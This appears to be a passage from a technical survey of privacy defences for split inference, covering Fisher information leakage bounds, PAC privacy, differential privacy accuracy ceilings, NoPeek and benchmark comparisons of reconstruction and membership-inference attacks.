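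This probably explains why adversarial training did not help by itself. At ε = 1 on MNIST, the plain encoder reached 42.8 per cent accuracy, while the adversarially trained one reached 32.9 per cent. Adding noise during adversarial training lowered accuracy further, to 11.8 per cent. The 51.4 per cent in the table came from combining adversarial training and noise with contrastive training, which pulls representations of the same class together and pushes different classes apart.

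The tests did not include NoPeek's penalty on distance correlation. Distance correlation stays the same when all representations shrink by the same factor, so a low score alone implies nothing about the Lipschitz constant or how much noise a client would need to add.

### Fisher information leakage

Maeng and colleagues limit the attacker's reconstruction error directly, without asking whether two inputs are hard to tell apart. The client adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the representation f(x). Let J be the Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes per unit change in each input value. The Fisher information matrix is

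I(x) = JᵀJ / σ²

Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, equals the sum of all the squared entries of J divided by σ². Dividing this by d, the number of input values, gives the Fisher information leakage:

dFIL(x) = Tr(I(x)) / d

Suppose the input is one number x and the client sends 3x plus noise with σ = 0.3. Then J is 3 and dFIL is 9/0.09 = 100. An attacker who divides the message by 3 has an average squared error of 0.01, which is 1/dFIL. By a classical theorem, the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased attacker can do better, and for any number of input values

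MSE ≥ 1/dFIL(x)

"Unbiased" means that the attacker's guesses for any given input average to that input. Calculating J is far easier than finding a global Lipschitz constant, because it requires only the encoder's response at one input. The encoder has to be smooth, so Maeng and colleagues replace ReLU with a similar smooth function. They also replace max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, with averaging.

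Fisher information adds across messages with independent noise. A client that sends 100 copies of the same representation, each with fresh noise, therefore multiplies dFIL by 100 and cuts the minimum error to a hundredth, just as averaging the copies would.

### Attackers who know what images look like

Real attackers are rarely unbiased. If 1/dFIL is 10 and pixel values run from 0 to 1, the bound implies an error of at least 10, yet an attacker who ignores the message and always guesses mid-grey has an error of at most 0.25. A trained decoder also uses what it has learned about typical images, and in Maeng and colleagues' tests such decoders had errors below the bound.

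Their second bound holds for any attacker. It uses the van Trees inequality, which adds a term for what the attacker knows in advance:

MSE ≥ 1 / (average dFIL + Tr(S)/d)

S measures how sharply an input's probability changes as the input changes. For one normally distributed number with standard deviation τ, S is 1/τ². If τ is 0.1 in the example above, the bound is 1/(100 + 100) = 0.005, compared with 0.01 for an attacker who has only the message or only the prior knowledge.

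The error is now an average over all inputs as well as over the noise. A separate bound for each input is impossible, because an attacker who always guesses the same photograph is exactly right whenever that photograph is the input.

The theorem requires a smooth probability density. Natural images do not have one, since almost every random change to a photograph produces something that is no longer a natural image. Maeng and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise to the images themselves and trained a model to estimate S. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the bound held against every attack they tried on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With 0.01, attacks on CIFAR-10 achieved errors below the bound, probably because the estimate of S was wrong. A bound that relies on an estimated S is therefore not a guarantee of the kind that clipping and noise provide.

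Smoothing also changes what the bound protects, because the error is measured against the smoothed image. If the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, an attacker who recovered the clean photograph perfectly would still have an error of 0.0625. A proven minimum error of 0.0625 or less therefore does not rule out perfect recovery of the clean photograph.

Maeng and colleagues used dFIL to set the noise for split inference and trained the networks to need less of it. They added noise during training, made the representation smaller, and penalised the squared entries of J relative to the squared length of the representation. This penalty rewards a weaker response to changes without rewarding mere shrinkage. These are the accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in per cent, where the undefended network scored 92.7:

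| Cut | 1/dFIL = 10, noise only | 1/dFIL = 10, with special training | 1/dFIL = 100, noise only | 1/dFIL = 100, with special training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first layer | 10.7 | 74.4 | 10.1 | 58.0 |
| After block 4 | 22.1 | 91.4 | 12.9 | 84.3 |
| After block 6 | 78.5 | 92.4 | 33.5 | 87.6 |

The special training did not always help. For a language model that classified film reviews, with a late cut and 1/dFIL = 10, it lowered accuracy from 90.3 to 83.0 per cent.

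Reconstructions became worse as dFIL fell, but networks with the same dFIL did not resist attack equally well. Splitting the network at a deeper layer often protected images better than expected from dFIL, so Maeng and colleagues warn against using dFIL to rank different systems.

### Using the whole spectrum

One reason is that dFIL reduces the Fisher information matrix to a single average. The matrix has d eigenvalues, each measuring how much the message reveals about one direction, meaning one particular combination of pixel changes. An encoder may convey some directions precisely and others hardly at all. In August 2026, Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, proved a bound that uses all the eigenvalues:

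MSE ≥ (1/d) · Tr[(average I(x) + S)⁻¹]

The earlier bound takes the inverse of a trace, and this one takes the trace of an inverse. Suppose an image has two pixels, and the message reveals one with an error of 0.01 and the other with an error of 1. The eigenvalues are 100 and 1. Without prior knowledge (S = 0), the bounds are:

- **Inverse of the trace:** 2/(100 + 1) ≈ 0.02
- **Trace of the inverse:** ½ · (1/100 + 1/1) = 0.505

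The new bound equals the attacker's actual average error. The old bound is 25 times too low because the well-conveyed pixel dominates the sum. With prior knowledge of S = 4 for each pixel, equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.5, the old bound becomes 0.018 and the new one 0.105. The new bound is never lower than the old one, and the two are equal when all the eigenvalues are the same.

Hwang and colleagues tested the bound on artificial Gaussian data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, using linear encoders and the first layers of image classifiers, and it held against every attack they tried. For Gaussian data and linear encoders, the error of the best possible attack exactly equalled the bound. For deep trained encoders, the attacks reconstructed inputs much less accurately than the bound allows, so the bound may be loose or the attacks may have been weak.

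They estimated S with public diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. This method passed a consistency check more often than the older one but still failed it in some directions. They smoothed the images with a standard deviation of 0.1, so a proven minimum error of 0.01 or less does not rule out perfect recovery of the clean image.

### Encoders without noise

Most dependence-reduction defences, including NoPeek, add no noise. dFIL is then infinite and the earlier bound is zero. Hwang and colleagues prove that some error must remain if there are directions to which the encoder does not respond for any input. If U lists these directions,

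MSE ≥ (1/d) · Tr[(UᵀSU)⁻¹]

In the two-pixel example, if the encoder sends only the first pixel, the attacker must guess the second from prior knowledge. With S = 4, the minimum average error is ½ · ¼ = 0.125.

The bound is above zero only if the encoder discards the same direction for every input. An encoder that discards one detail from photographs of cats and a different one from photographs of lorries may therefore have a bound of zero.

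Hwang and colleagues relaxed the condition in their tests by counting a direction as discarded if its eigenvalue was below one ten-thousandth of the largest. The bound held in every test at this threshold, but some attacks beat it when the threshold was one hundredth. No threshold above zero is safe in principle. An encoder that multiplies a pixel by 0.001 gives it an eigenvalue of a millionth, but without noise an attacker can multiply by 1,000 and recover the pixel exactly. The results for noise-free encoders are therefore useful estimates, and only the version with a threshold of zero is proven.

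The theory also extends to LPIPS, which compares images using the internal features of an image classifier and matches human judgements better than pixel error does. No attack broke the LPIPS bound, but the bound hardly changed as the encoder discarded more information, so it is of little use for measuring how much a smaller representation helps.

### FSInfo

Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis*, combine the eigenvalues in another way. Their measure, FSInfo, is

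½ · [(1/d) · average of ln det I(x) − ln(2πe)]

The determinant, det I(x), is the product of the eigenvalues, so FSInfo depends on their geometric mean, which is 10 for eigenvalues of 100 and 1. The corresponding minimum error is 1/10, which lies between the other two bounds, 0.02 and 0.505.

Deng and colleagues define leakage as the attacker's certainty, meaning how little the guesses vary for a given input. This definition makes sense only for unbiased attackers, which the paper assumes. Without that assumption, leakage would be infinite for an attacker who always guessed the same grey image, despite learning nothing.

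Zero eigenvalues cause the opposite problem. If the encoder completely discards one direction, the determinant is 0 and FSInfo is minus infinity, even if an attacker can recover everything else. Deng and colleagues use only the diagonal of the matrix, mainly to save time, and this also usually avoids the problem.

They tested FSInfo on image classifiers with CIFAR-10 and MNIST. On CIFAR-10, its correlation with the error of a trained decoder was 0.99 for both VGG-5 and ResNet-18, higher than for dFIL, distance correlation or mutual information. Each correlation came from only four cut layers, so these results are weak evidence for ranking the measures. FSInfo was higher in wider networks. During training it fell, then rose as the network began to overfit, which suggests that a client should measure leakage on the finished encoder.

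### PAC privacy

*PAC Privacy* (2022) introduced a guarantee that does not require the client to analyse the encoder's internal workings. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory. Xiao and Devadas (2025), in *PAC Privacy and Black-Box Privatization*, describe the guarantee as a game. A client draws an input from a known distribution and sends the message. An attacker who knows the distribution and the whole procedure, but not the random choices, returns a guess. The client decides beforehand what counts as a success, such as an exact copy, a salary correct to within $1,000 or the right identity. The guarantee limits every possible attacker's probability of success.

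The client finds the necessary noise by simulation. It runs the encoder on many sample inputs, measures how much the outputs vary in each direction, and adds more noise where they vary more. For a single number with variance s², Gaussian noise with variance s²/(2B) keeps the mutual information between input and message below B nats. If an attacker would succeed with probability q without the message and p with it, then

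p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ B

With B = 0.1, an attacker can improve from 50 to at most 72 per cent, or from 1 to 8 per cent.

The same inequality also limits an honest server, because predicting the class is a guess about the input. To be right 90 per cent of the time on ten equally common classes, the server needs at least 1.76 nats of information. With that much information, an attacker who has to pick the right photograph from 60,000 can succeed at most 21 per cent of the time. But a yes-or-no attribute contains at most 0.69 nats, so a limit of 1.76 nats does not restrict how accurately an attacker can infer one.

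Xiao, Suh and Devadas (2024), in *Formal Privacy Proof of Data Encoding*, applied PAC privacy to encodings that mask, mix or reorder data and then add noise. Their analysis gave better trade-offs between privacy and usefulness for both reconstruction and membership inference than earlier ways of calculating the privacy loss. They also proved that no encoding that allows effective learning can be as secure as encryption in the worst case.

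Hwang and colleagues object that nobody has tested the PAC bounds against realistic attacks. *SIMD-PAC-DB* (2026) uses PAC privacy for database queries, whose results contain far fewer numbers than a typical representation. Xiao and Devadas themselves call for more research on the practical advantages and note that simulating a large neural network can take a lot of computation.

### What a large average error can hide

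An attacker can learn one fact about an image almost exactly even when the pixel error is high. Suppose a client sends only the average brightness of a CIFAR-10 photograph, with noise of standard deviation 0.001. Each of the 3,072 pixel values contributes 1/3,072 to the average, so 1/dFIL is 3,072² · 0.001² ≈ 9.4. Maeng and colleagues considered the attacker's error relatively high at a value of 10, yet here the server learns the brightness almost perfectly. In a close-up photograph of skin, brightness could reveal skin colour. Maeng and colleagues leave attribute inference to future work.

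The task may also reveal what the input looks like. Hwang and colleagues averaged all MNIST images with the same label and found that the averages looked surprisingly like individual digits, especially 0, 1 and 7. An attacker who knows only the label can therefore produce a fair likeness. A good classifier needs that label, so no defence can keep high accuracy on MNIST and also prevent this kind of reconstruction. Average images of cats, however, do not resemble any particular cat.

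PAC privacy can also fail to protect rare inputs. The output of the rare-group encoder described earlier has a variance of only 0.001, so a budget of 0.1 nats requires noise with a standard deviation of about 0.07. A message near +1 or −1, which only members of the group send, would still reveal the sender's bit almost with certainty.

Maeng and colleagues suggest calculating dFIL for each input and treating the leakiest ones separately. This would identify inputs that need more noise, but if the client adjusts the noise level to a private input, the level itself can reveal something about that input. The dFIL formula assumes a fixed σ and does not account for this leak. Singh and colleagues address this problem with a noisy test that uses the same noise level for every message it releases but refuses some inputs.

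## Accuracy costs compared at equal protection

Papers on dependence-reduction defences commonly state that differential privacy reduces accuracy more than these defences do. For strong local differential privacy, this follows from the accuracy ceiling, which no encoder or training method can overcome. The experiments cited for the claim are less conclusive, because a fair test compares accuracy at equal protection and they rarely do this. Vepakomma and colleagues compared NoPeek with random noise that had no ε and was added to a network never trained with noise. Singh and colleagues compared two guarantees at the same ε, but the guarantees differ greatly in strength.

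### The same limit on reconstruction error

Maeng and colleagues ran such a test for split inference on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 cut after block 4. Both versions added Gaussian noise to the representation. One set the noise by Fisher information leakage (dFIL), the other by differential privacy, after retraining the encoder so that clipping alone would not reduce accuracy. In each row of the table, the two versions have the same proven minimum for the squared error of an unbiased attacker, with pixels from 0 to 1:

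| Minimum error | Accuracy, noise set by dFIL | Accuracy, noise set by differential privacy | Implied ε | Highest accuracy possible at that ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 93.09% | 64.64% | 10.1 | 62.2% |
| 0.0001 | 93.11% | 56.68% | 7.8 | 54.7% |
| 0.001 | 92.52% | 46.46% | 5.5 | 45.8% |
| 0.01 | 87.52% | 33% | 3.3 | 35.2% |

The last two columns follow from the paper's formulas. The private version uses Rényi differential privacy of order 2, which limits an average instead of the ratio for every single message. For any inputs x and x′, the average of [p(z | x) / p(z | x′)]² over the messages z that x′ produces is at most e^ε. An earlier theorem converts this into a minimum error:

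MSE ≥ 1 / [4(e^ε − 1)]

A minimum error of 0.00001 therefore requires e^ε = 25,001, or ε = 10.1, and a minimum of 0.01 requires e^ε = 26, or ε = 3.3. Under the ordinary definition with δ = 10⁻⁵, the same amounts of noise correspond to ε of about 18 and 8.8, so even the strictest private version had a weak formal guarantee.

The amount of noise limits the server's accuracy. For this guarantee, the clipping length C divided by the noise's standard deviation σ is √ε/2. Without a message, the server would be right a tenth of the time. A message with that much noise can raise its accuracy to at most Φ(√ε/2 − 1.28), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and Φ(−1.28) ≈ 0.1. Three of the four results are slightly above this limit, so the noise was probably somewhat weaker than the guarantee requires, possibly because the paper's formula gives σ where the theory requires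 σ². The correct noise would have widened the accuracy gap further, and better training could not have closed it.

### Why the comparison favours dFIL

The comparison uses proven minimum errors. dFIL measures how a particular encoder responds to a particular input, which is exactly what its error bound requires. Differential privacy has to cover every pair of inputs, and converting ε to a minimum error then makes the bound much looser.

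Suppose the input is a single pixel between 0 and 1, and the client sends it with Gaussian noise of variance 0.1. The minimum error under dFIL is 0.1, and an unbiased attacker achieves exactly that. The Rényi ε is 1/0.1 = 10, and at that value the theorem guarantees an error of only 0.000011, almost 9,000 times smaller than the error the attacker achieves. The private version with 64.64 per cent accuracy was therefore probably much harder to attack than its proven minimum error of 0.00001 suggests.

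All four levels also gave little protection against reconstruction. A squared error of 0.01 means a typical pixel is off by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a photograph with that much random error is still easy to recognise.

The private version is less accurate, but it limits what a server can learn about any attribute of any input, even if the server uses prior knowledge. At the strictest setting, a server that must decide which of two known photographs it received is right at most 82 per cent of the time. The dFIL bound sets no such limit. Maeng and colleagues attacked noisy images with a diffusion model. At 1/dFIL = 49.5, the attack reconstructed a photograph of a white car on a red background as another white car on red, but the car had a different design, so the pixel error was high.

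InfoDecom removes information from the representation before adding noise. Deng and colleagues report that this reduces the noise needed for a given theoretical privacy level, so the model loses less accuracy.

### Laplace noise and NoPeek on the same network

In *Practical Defences Against Model Inversion Attacks for Split Neural Networks*, Titcombe, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2021) compared NoPeek with noise at the cut layer. They trained small convolutional classifiers on 40,000 MNIST digits, and a decoder on 5,000 other digits paired with their representations. They tried NoPeek weights and Laplace noise scales from 0.1 to 1.0.

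Noise at scale 0.5 blurred the reconstructions but left the broad shape of each digit, and at scale 1.0 nothing was recognisable. NoPeek's reconstructions stayed clear but became more typical of their class, so a slanted 1, for example, came out upright. NoPeek therefore hid the individual's handwriting but not which digit they had written.

Titcombe and colleagues conclude that a client should combine NoPeek with noise. They also recommend NoPeek where the class is sensitive, as in a test for a disease, and noise where individual identity matters, as in face recognition. These last two recommendations seem reversed, since NoPeek left the class visible.

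Their appendix gives the accuracy of networks that trained with noise, NoPeek or both. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the distance correlation between input and representation in brackets:

| Noise scale | Without NoPeek | NoPeek weight 0.1 | NoPeek weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 98.04 (0.47) | 97.90 (0.37) |
| 0.1 | 98.19 (0.80) | 97.84 (0.47) | 98.00 (0.41) |
| 0.2 | 98.00 (0.81) | 97.98 (0.49) | 97.46 (0.41) |
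| 0.5 | 98.24 (0.80) | 97.52 (0.53) | 97.38 (0.44) |

The accuracies are all within 0.9 percentage points of each other, so neither defence reduces accuracy much on this easy task. But the reconstructions came from networks that received noise only after training, and the largest noise scale in the table is half the one that destroyed the images. The table therefore doesn't show how much the strongest protection demonstrated would reduce accuracy.

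Noise alone left the distance correlation at about 0.8 at every scale, although noise of scale 0.5 visibly damaged the decoder's reconstructions. NoPeek more than halved the distance correlation, yet its reconstructions remained clear. Ranking the defences by distance correlation would therefore have put NoPeek far ahead, but judging them by the decoder's images would have favoured strong noise.

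Noise that Titcombe and colleagues added after training reduced accuracy more in networks with a higher NoPeek weight. They suggest that NoPeek packs the representations more closely, so the same noise reduces accuracy more. Combining the two defences may therefore reduce accuracy by more than their separate reductions added together, unless the server's layers are also trained with the noise.

### Benchmarks with several defences

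*SIMBA*, by Singh, Sharma and colleagues, is a benchmark for split inference that runs many defences on the same models against the same attacks, including several reconstruction attacks that each assume different background knowledge. Zhang (2021), in *Computational Privacy with Split Learning*, varied the attacker's knowledge in more detail, changing how many pairs of inputs and representations had leaked and whether the attacker knew the model's weights and the general distribution of the data. Zhang measured the accuracy of attribute inference as well as the quality of reconstructions.

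For language models, *VFLAIR-LLM* tests nine defences against three attacks that recover text and two that recover labels. The server follows the protocol and knows all the model's weights. Each defence receives a score that combines the attack's success with the accuracy on the task, weighted equally, where 1 would be ideal. These are scores for BERT on the SST-2 film reviews, with the defence applied to both ends of the client's model:

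| Defence and setting | Against text recovery | Against label inference | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MID, strongest penalty (0.5) | 0.935 | 0.768 | 0.851 |
| MID, weakest penalty (0.00001) | 0.918 | 0.728 | 0.823 |
| Adversarial training, best setting | 0.887 | 0.744 | 0.815 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 50 | 0.855 | 0.721 | 0.788 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 500 | 0.616 | 0.686 | 0.651 |
| Setting 97% of values to zero | 0.691 | 0.717 | 0.704 |

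MID, which penalises mutual information, ranked first on this task and on a test of grammatical acceptability. But the benchmark tested differential privacy only at ε = 50, 70, 100 and 500, where the formal guarantee is meaningless. Differential privacy's score rose with each reduction in ε, down to the smallest value tested. The ranking therefore shows only that MID did better than very weak noise, not which defence is best at the noise level that suits differential privacy.

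Making MID's penalty 50,000 times stronger changed the combined score by less than 0.03, so most of the protection can't come from the penalty. The random layer that MID adds may protect the text by itself, or the attacks may work poorly on a model with an extra layer.

MID and adversarial training always adapt the model, whereas noise can be added after training. In one set of tests, accuracy fell steeply when the client added noise to a finished model. The loss was milder when the model trained with the noise, so some of the loss of accuracy attributed to noise comes from adding it without retraining. Adversarial training was not reliably better, since its accuracy collapsed in one of the tests that protected both ends.

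### Noise without an ε

Titcombe and colleagues report the scale of their noise but no ε. They note that one could treat the noise as local differential privacy, but they do not clip the representation, so the scale alone does not guarantee any privacy. A network trained with noise of scale 0.5 can learn to make its representations ten times larger, so the noise has little effect. This may be why the network with the most noise had the highest accuracy in their table.

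Politis and Pappas also give no ε for their split language model, but they state the clipping length, so it can be calculated. Each row of a message has a length of at most 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.35 per coordinate. For a single row, that gives an ε of about 40 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and each message contains 32 real rows. The noise may still help against particular attacks, but it should not count as an example of differential privacy with little loss of accuracy.

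### An ε that covers only part of the message

Ryu and colleagues report that noise that stopped a reconstruction attack reduced accuracy only slightly. Their method limits the largest coordinate of the representation to B and adds Laplace noise with scale 2B/ε to each coordinate, which gives each one the stated ε. But two inputs can differ in every coordinate, so the values of ε add up. With 4,096 coordinates, a stated ε of 1 is a total of 4,096. For a total of 1, the client would need to add 4,096 times as much noise.

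The choice of B may also explain why Ryu and colleagues, unlike Pham and colleagues and Du and colleagues, who found that noise did less harm at deeper layers, found that it worked better with fewer layers on the client. Ryu and colleagues set B to the median, over 100 training images, of the largest coordinate. This was about 230 to 250 after one convolutional layer, but between 7,500 and 16,400 after two. The noise grew with B, and probably obscured the many coordinates that were much smaller than the largest.

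The stated ε can also leave out repeated messages, as in the heart-signal study by Abuadbba and colleagues. Comparing two methods at equal ε is meaningful only if ε includes the same sources of privacy loss for both.

### Attacks that were too weak

A defence looks better when the attack used to test it does not take it into account. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed this with five defences against membership inference on CIFAR-10. One of them, HAMP, replaces a classifier's confidence values with random ones in the same order. The standard attack relies on those values, and it identified only 2.1 per cent of the training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The attack's success almost tripled when Aerni and colleagues checked whether the classifier correctly labelled 18 slightly altered copies of each image,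 instead of using the confidence values.

The attack that Ryu and colleagues used has a similar weakness. It searches for an image whose representation matches the noisy message, but no image would produce that noise. A decoder trained on noisy messages could learn to allow for the noise, so it would be a harder test of the defence.

Politis and Pappas tested their attack on planted leaks of known size. When the leak covered 4 per cent of the data, the attack recovered only 0.35 more tokens per hundred than constant guessing, no better than at 2 per cent coverage. The margin rose to 4.2 tokens per hundred at 10 per cent coverage and 22.5 at 30 per cent. A near-zero result from this attack therefore doesn't rule out a small leak.

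They also ran a stronger attack on the system without its defence. It identified up to 28.5 per cent of tokens, against 4.4 per cent for guessing, but did no better than guessing once the defence was on. On another set of recordings, the same attack failed even without a defence, so its failure against the defended system would not have shown that the defence worked. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026), a newer testing framework for split language models, includes such controls in each test and records what the attacker could see and already knew.

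### Averages that hide the worst-off records

Aerni and colleagues also measured how much leakage varies between training images. They trained 20,000 classifiers, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images, and calculated the attack's success for each image. At the same false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the attack correctly identified members 4 per cent of the time on average, but 99.9 per cent of the time for the most vulnerable image. The most vulnerable images had wrong labels or unusual contents, such as a boat on land.

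Few researchers can train 20,000 models, so Aerni and colleagues insert 500 canaries, which are artificial records designed to be as vulnerable as the worst real ones, and train 64 models, each with a random selection of them. Mislabelled photographs work well as canaries against most defences, but a defence that ignores labels needs different ones, such as images from another collection.

Testing the defences with canaries changed their ranking. One of the five trains its final model only on synthetic images and had seemed among the most private, but the attack identified 72.2 per cent of its canaries, the second-worst result.

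Reconstruction tests usually report an average error, but reconstruction quality varies between images. Maeng and colleagues found that images with simple shapes and strong colour contrast were easier to recover. Two defences with the same average error could therefore expose very different numbers of people.

### Differential privacy as a practical defence

Aerni and colleagues then questioned the usual claim that defences without a formal guarantee are more accurate than DP-SGD. None of the original papers on the five defences had compared its method with a DP-SGD classifier above 80 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Aerni and colleagues trained two more accurate DP-SGD classifiers with recent techniques, such as averaging each example's gradient over several altered copies of the image. They reduced the noise until the classifiers reached 88 and 91 per cent, which made the formal guarantees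 meaningless, with an ε above 3,000 for the first and above 10⁸ for the second.

Against the strongest attacks and canaries, both the 91 per cent and the 88 per cent classifiers still protected members better than any of the five defences did at similar accuracy. The attack was at least 5.5 times as successful against those defences as against the 91 per cent classifier. HAMP, the most private of the five, leaked ten times as much as the 88 per cent classifier and was slightly less accurate.

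This weakens the general claim that differential privacy reduces accuracy more than rival defences do. Much of the loss comes from the noise needed to prove a formal guarantee, so a defence without one should be compared with a differentially private method whose noise has been reduced until both are equally accurate. Even then, DP-SGD may not protect every record. It also failed to protect the most vulnerable images when Aerni and colleagues tuned it to about 92 per cent accuracy. They tested only membership inference on one image dataset, so their results do not establish how mild noise at the cut layer compares with NoPeek. That comparison would require setting both defences to the same accuracy, training a decoder against each, and reporting results for the most vulnerable inputs.

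### Checking a stated ε against the accuracy

Readers can check many published results with the accuracy ceiling. If the most common class makes up a share p of the inputs, the highest possible accuracy with δ = 0 is

e^ε · p / (e^ε · p + 1 − p)

This formula allows for unequal classes. At ε = 1, the highest possible accuracy on a yes-or-no task is 73 per cent if the two answers are equally common, but 85 per cent if one answer applies to 68 per cent of the inputs. The formula applies only when the network classifies randomised inputs.

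*Local Differential Privacy for Deep Learning* (Arachchige, Bertok and colleagues, 2019) reports 91 to 96 per cent accuracy at ε = 0.5. Its system, LATENT, converts the output of the convolutional layers into a string of bits and randomises it before it leaves the client. At ε = 0.5, a classifier that sees only the randomised bits can be at most 62 per cent accurate with two equally common classes and 15 per cent with ten. To allow 91 per cent, one class would have to make up at least 86 per cent of the inputs. Unless the test inputs were that unbalanced or reached the classifier without randomisation, the true ε must have been larger than 0.5.

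A small total ε reduces accuracy especially sharply when the bit string is long. *A Comprehensive Survey on Local Differential Privacy Toward Data Statistics and Analysis* (2020) gives LATENT's sensitivity as the number of bits times the number of layers. If the sensitivity is 1,000 and ε is 0.5, standard randomised response keeps each bit with a probability of e^0.0005 / (1 + e^0.0005), or 50.01 per cent, so the output is almost pure noise. LATENT uses a modified scheme that preserves more of the string.

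A related method in *Local Differential Privacy for Federated Learning* (2022) randomises a quarter of the string heavily and the other three quarters lightly. This helps accuracy, but the lightly randomised bits also count towards ε. If the client keeps a bit with 90 per cent probability and flips it otherwise, that bit alone requires an ε of ln 9, or about 2.2.

The check can also give a minimum ε where a paper states none. The network of Titcombe and colleagues needed a total ε of at least 6 to classify 98.24 per cent of noisy MNIST digits correctly. However, a result below the ceiling does not prove that the stated ε is right. Titcombe and colleagues give the heart-signal network's accuracy as roughly 90 per cent at ε = 10, which is well below the ceiling, but the same study's result for ε = 1 was above it.

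### Reported accuracy costs

The table lists the accuracy losses reported for the main methods. The methods differ in what they protect, so a smaller loss does not by itself mean a better defence. Accuracies are in per cent, and a dash means the source gives only the loss or no comparable figure.

| Method | Data | Guarantee or attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD (Rao and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | ε = 8 for each training image | over 95 | 81.4 |
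| DP-SGD (VaultGemma) | HellaSwag | ε ≤ 2 for each training sequence | 61.0 | 39.1 |
| Noise set by differential privacy (Maeng and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | Minimum error 0.01, ordinary ε about 8.8 for each message | about 93 | 33 |
| Noise set by dFIL (Maeng and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | Minimum error 0.01 for unbiased attackers | about 93 | 87.5 |
| Noise on whole texts (Du and colleagues) | SST-2 | Stated ε = 8, probably about 19 | 91.8 | 87.4 |
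| Laplace noise (Abuadbba and colleagues) | Heartbeats | Stated ε = 1, without a valid total | 98.9 | 50 |
| Laplace noise (Ryu and colleagues) | House numbers | Stopped a reconstruction attack | – | 0.5 lower |
| Laplace noise (Ryu and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | Stopped a reconstruction attack | – | 12.5 lower |
| Laplace noise, scale 0.5 (Titcombe and colleagues) | MNIST | No ε; decoder recovered broad shapes | – | 98.2 |
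| NoPeek, weight 0.5 (Titcombe and colleagues) | MNIST | Decoder recovered typical digits | – | 97.9 |
| Distance correlation, α = 0.4 (Zhu and colleagues) | CIFAR-100, training images | Passive attack's error rose from 0.022 to 0.041 | 96.3 | 94.3 |
| LightSplit, 32 times compression (Cihangiroglu and colleagues) | CIFAR-100 | No guarantee | 59.5 | 51 to 53 |
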